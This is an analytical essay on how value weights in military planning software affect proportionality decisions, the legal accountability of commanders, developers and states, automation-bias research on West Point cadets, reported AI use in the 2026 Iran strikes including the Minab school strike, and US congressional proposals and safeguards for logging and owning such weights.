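| Analyst who averaged the weights | How much the commanders disagreed | The formula, and whether the disagreement stays visible |
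| Developer | That a weight loses its meaning when its range changes | Whether the program accepts a new range with old weights |
| Officer who widened the range | That the range had changed, but perhaps not why it mattered | The range, and whether to tell anyone |
| Forecasters | How uncertain the figure of 30 is | The forecast |
| Military lawyer | The law and the forecast, but the weights only if someone shows them | The advice to the commander |
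| Approving commander | Whatever the screen and the staff tell him | The decision |

The developer could have prevented the error most easily, by blocking the program from ranking plans until somebody had rescored the wider range. The officer who widened the range had a sensible reason and may never have heard of swing weighting. The earlier commanders did nothing wrong. The approving commander had the most authority and, although he knew the least about the technology, he did not need to understand the model to catch the mistake. If the screen had shown that the weights now equated one soldier's death with 3.2 civilian deaths, instead of 1.6, he could have asked why.

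### What the law asks of the commander

A commander's legal responsibility depends on what he could reasonably have expected when he gave the order. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This is a fuller version of the "reasonable military commander" standard used by the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing.

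The weights are not part of that test. The commander at the bridge knew that the staff expected 30 civilian deaths. A court would ask whether 30 deaths were excessive for what plan A gained and whether plan B was a practicable alternative, and the program's ranking of plan A first would not settle either question.

A commander has a weaker excuse when a weight is wrong than when a forecast is wrong, as long as the aid shows him the expected deaths. If his staff wrongly told him to expect three civilian deaths and he had no reason to doubt them, he could argue that he acted reasonably on the information he had. If the aid shows only total scores, he may honestly not know how many people a plan will probably kill, but a reasonable commander would ask for the number.

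An unlawful attack is not always a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally and knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Carelessly accepting a default setting would not normally meet that test.

Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. The Rome Statute also requires that a military commander knew of the crimes or should have known, given the circumstances. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute required that the commander knew or "had reason to know", and its judges interpreted "had reason to know" to mean having information that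 put the commander on notice.

This doctrine fits decision aids badly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A program cannot commit a crime, and the officer who widened the range without meaning any harm did not commit one. It would fit better if a staff officer lowered the weight on civilians to get plainly unlawful attacks approved, and the commander ignored signs of this.

State responsibility provides some of the missing accountability. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the First Additional Protocol repeats this rule. If an attack violates the law of war, the state owes compensation where the case demands it, even if ten people each contributed a little and none of them is guilty of a crime. But victims can seldom enforce that duty, and the US usually makes condolence payments without admitting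 liability.

The company that writes the software is also hard to sue in the US. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if they followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of dangers they knew about. A company that builds in weights that the army approved would have a good chance of using that defence.

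### Does weapons policy cover software that only recommends?

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether the law would forbid a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. A program that compares plans is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it is arguably part of a force's method of warfare if the force attacks whatever the program ranks first. States have not settled the question. The US has not joined the Protocol, though it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

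Even a careful review would miss a lot if it happened only once, before an army started using the software, because the program might recommend plan A with one set of weights and plan B with another. Reviewers would need to test it across the full range of weights that commanders could enter, and review it again whenever someone changed the criteria or the formula.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers some functions short of firing, such as pointing out or prioritising targets for an operator, when software in a semi-autonomous weapon performs them. Planning software that is not part of a weapon is outside its main subject.

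The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A House bill would make the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including operational planning and the choice of weapons. The rules would cover the tool at the bridge if it used AI, but perhaps not if it were an ordinary spreadsheet with the same weights.

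Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that many planners with different expertise normally check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. That fairly describes a large learned model, but an additive value model is easy to inspect if someone keeps the inputs. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight by Congress, but worries that the government will be slow to loosen the controls as the technology improves.

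### Is the approval a real decision?

Most of these rules depend on a person who can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it deserves trust.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who took part in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

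Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser was still being tested and trained or had finished. The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

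| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to follow wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice coded as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging human approval because it excludes rounds in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of AI. By this estimate, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

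The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues say this analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds would have included it. The reported total is 516, so the analysis seems to include nearly all of those rounds, whether or not the AI disagreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also say that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

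The experiment also doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The public scored only 52 percent in practice, when guessing would give about 50, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They were also students rather than officers with combat experience.

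Choosing between plans for the bridge differs from this task because no guide contains the right answer. An officer may notice that a supposed tank is really a bus, but he cannot look up whether civilian deaths deserve a weight of 0.42. The experiment also measured only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they would notice something the software had left out, such as a plan it removed before anyone saw the list.

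Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Some lawyers think that checking recommendations is not enough, even if officers do it well. In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, Taylor Woodcock argues that software intended to assess proportionality is unfit for the job because it reaches its answer in a substantively different way from a person reasoning about the law. Woodcock adds that even software that only supplies intelligence can shape a commander's legal reasoning through its errors, biases and opacity. Dorsey's objections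 to turning proportionality into arithmetic, described earlier, support a similar conclusion.

One answer is that a ranking by weights need not settle any legal question if lawyers assess every plan before the program ranks them. But a busy staff may ask its lawyers to review only the top two plans, and the weights then determine which plans get legal review.

Kahn and colleagues instead treat automation bias as mainly a matter of human error and training. But when senior people write procedures telling officers to follow the algorithm without thinking critically, they blame those senior people. Their results provide some evidence that training reduces acceptance of bad advice in a quick recognition task, but little evidence about Dorsey's longer-term worry that officers who use such tools for years will lose the ability to judge for themselves.

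An approval is a real decision only if the officer could realistically have refused. A headquarters could test this by recording how often officers reject or change the top plan, and by occasionally inserting a plan with a known fault during exercises. A low refusal rate alone would not show that officers are unable to refuse, since the recommendations might be good.

### AI in the 2026 strikes on Iran

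US officials have confirmed that AI helped with the campaign, but have disclosed little about how officers reviewed its output. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System. That work helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

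Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes, or about one every three minutes, and called the pace nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. Many teams work at once and staffs prepare target lists long before a war, so each target may have received more than three minutes of thought. Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively say AI made that pace possible, although US commanders have said that AI lets them act faster.

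A building that was military when an analyst added it to a list of targets prepared in advance may no longer be, so even a staff in a hurry has to recheck old entries as well as check new ones.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that they were two cruise missiles from a US airstrike and that they killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials reported a higher toll of at least 175, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*.

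Donald Trump blamed Iran for the strike, but two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a preliminary US military investigation had found that the US carried it out. Hegseth announced a full investigation in March without explicitly accepting fault. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

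According to Senator Schiff's office (2026), investigators reportedly handed in their findings in April, and senior officers were still reviewing them in July. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay the release until after the midterm elections, and by late that month the Pentagon had announced no release date.

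The most detailed claims about software come from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the unpublished review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

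If these sources are right, software contributed by passing on an old mistake that people failed to catch. Some retellings give software a larger role. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, presents an unpublished review with several causes as an official verdict on AI, although the article also lists outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

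People had apparently noticed the mistake before. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off, and why nobody had acted on an analyst's concerns. Just Security also cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

None of these accounts attributes the strike to how anyone weighted civilian lives. Higher weights would probably not have saved the school, because if a building is recorded as a military base with no civilians in it, the forecast of civilian deaths is zero, and multiplying it by a higher weight still gives zero.

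The warnings also matter legally. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a military base would have a defence under the Rome Statute, which normally requires intent and knowledge. But the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for some unlawful attacks on civilians. By that standard, an officer who knew of a specific warning and ignored it would be in a much worse position than one who never saw it. Neither the US nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a trial there is unlikely.

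Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old records with recent images could catch this kind of mistake, but its output could also become another result that officers trust too much.

### What Congress is considering

At a congressional hearing on September 16, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Senators had by then proposed several bills, which Just Security compared in July:

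- Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It would also require tests with realistic numbers of civilians present.
- Mark Kelly's would make the military keep records of targeting decisions.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audits of high-consequence uses of AI, and further human review when an output is uncertain or abnormal.
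- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need.
- Elissa Slotkin's would restrict three uses of AI, in nuclear launches, in domestic surveillance and in killing without appropriate human judgement.
- Kelly and Tom Cotton's would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it.

Parts of these proposals went into the annual defence bill. The Senate's version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, which it defines as being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law and understand the operational context. This definition suits a weapon better than a planning aid, since no one needs to terminate a ranking of plans but someone does need to know why one plan came first.

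The House's version includes the extension of Directive 3000.09 and calls for rules on traceability and human responsibility. Both versions would set up AI incident reporting. The two chambers have to agree on one text, which they typically pass in December or January. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging them to include strong safeguards.

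Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires the military to assess how an AI system will affect civilians before deploying it. It also finds that the bills offer little guidance on how much time and information a person needs to judge a recommendation, or on which records would let an investigator reconstruct a decision. No provision it describes deals with the value weights inside a planning tool.

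### Five measures for weights

An army could adopt several safeguards without waiting for Congress. The table compares each with the nearest existing policy or proposal.

| Measure | Nearest policy or proposal | What that would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each set of weights | Schiff's accountable commander | The people who set the weights and ranges earlier |
| Logged versions and ranges | Kelly's records, Gillibrand's audits, the House's traceability rules | Which settings to keep |
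| Rankings under other weights | Common in decision analysis, but in none of these bills | – |
| Expiry dates | None of these bills | – |
| Review after harm | Existing US civilian harm policy, and incident reporting in both defence bills | Harm from software that worked as designed |

The owner of the weights should be someone who can change and explain them, not a junior analyst named only to take the blame. In a live operation, the owner is normally the commander who approves the plan. When several units share weights, the owner should be the superior who authorised the sharing, much as the Army's senior review group approved the weights for the 2005 base closures.

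A useful log would contain the questions, each person's answers, the ranges, the value functions, the formula for combining answers, the software version and the forecasts on the screen at the time. In the bridge case, an investigator could use it to see within minutes that the range had doubled and the weights had not changed. The software can record all this automatically, so keeping the log would take little effort.

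If the screen showed rankings under other weights, the commander could see how much the ranking depends on a doubtful answer, such as the points for delay in the original interview. But a commander who already wants plan A could use the same display to find weights that justify it. The log should therefore record his weights before he sees any ranking, then any later changes and his reasons for them. When time is short, the screen could show only the smallest change in the weights that would put another plan first.

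An expiry date alone is not enough, because priorities can change within hours. One of the Finnish air commanders changed the order of his priorities between two operations, and US casualty thresholds could apply to one city block for a few hours. Weights should lapse when the mission, the commander or the ranges change, as well as after a set period. If they lapse during a battle, the program needs a safe fallback, such as showing the forecasts for each plan side by side without a total. It should not switch to equal weights, because it would then recommend plan A.

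After harm occurs, reviewers should assess the forecast separately from the weights. If the staff expected 30 civilian deaths and 30 people died, the forecast was accurate, and reviewers should ask whether the commander's priorities and his decision were acceptable. If 90 people died, they should start with the forecast. Just Security notes that most of the bills concentrate on technical failures, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm. An incident system focused on technical failures could miss the first case, because the software worked as its users had set it up to.

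Reviews also need staff, and the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian harm staff before the Iran war. In a case like Minab, it would help an army more to attach every analyst's warning to the target's record and block approval until a named officer had answered it.

### Would written weights become evidence against commanders?

A commander might reasonably fear seeing "one soldier equals 1.6 civilians" in a courtroom or a newspaper. He may then refuse to give weights, or he may give numbers that look humane and ignore the ranking the aid produces from them, which would make the records misleading.

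The number alone would not prove that the commander broke the law, because no treaty sets a permitted exchange rate. Even the limit of one civilian per soldier is only Luban's reading of the treaty. A court would still have to look at the expected harm and the military advantage of the particular attack. Other entries could be much more damaging, and investigators ought to have them. Examples are a near-zero weight on foreign civilians and a record that he knew of a practicable plan with far fewer deaths.

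If a commander acted carefully, the log could be his best defence, because the legal test depends on what he knew and could reasonably expect at the time. Without a record, he has to reconstruct his reasoning after the death toll is known, and a court may suspect him of inventing it. Having no weights on file would not protect him either, because the court could still consider messages, forecasts and witnesses.

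US military aviation offers a partial model for encouraging honesty. After a crash, safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak freely about mistakes, and the military does not use those statements to discipline them. A separate legal investigation collects its own evidence. An army could protect a commander's candid explanation of his weights in the same way, while leaving the log open to legal investigators. But confidentiality might encourage openness less among commanders than among pilots, who want to prevent the next crash because they may be on board. A badly chosen weight on civilian lives puts a commander in less personal danger.
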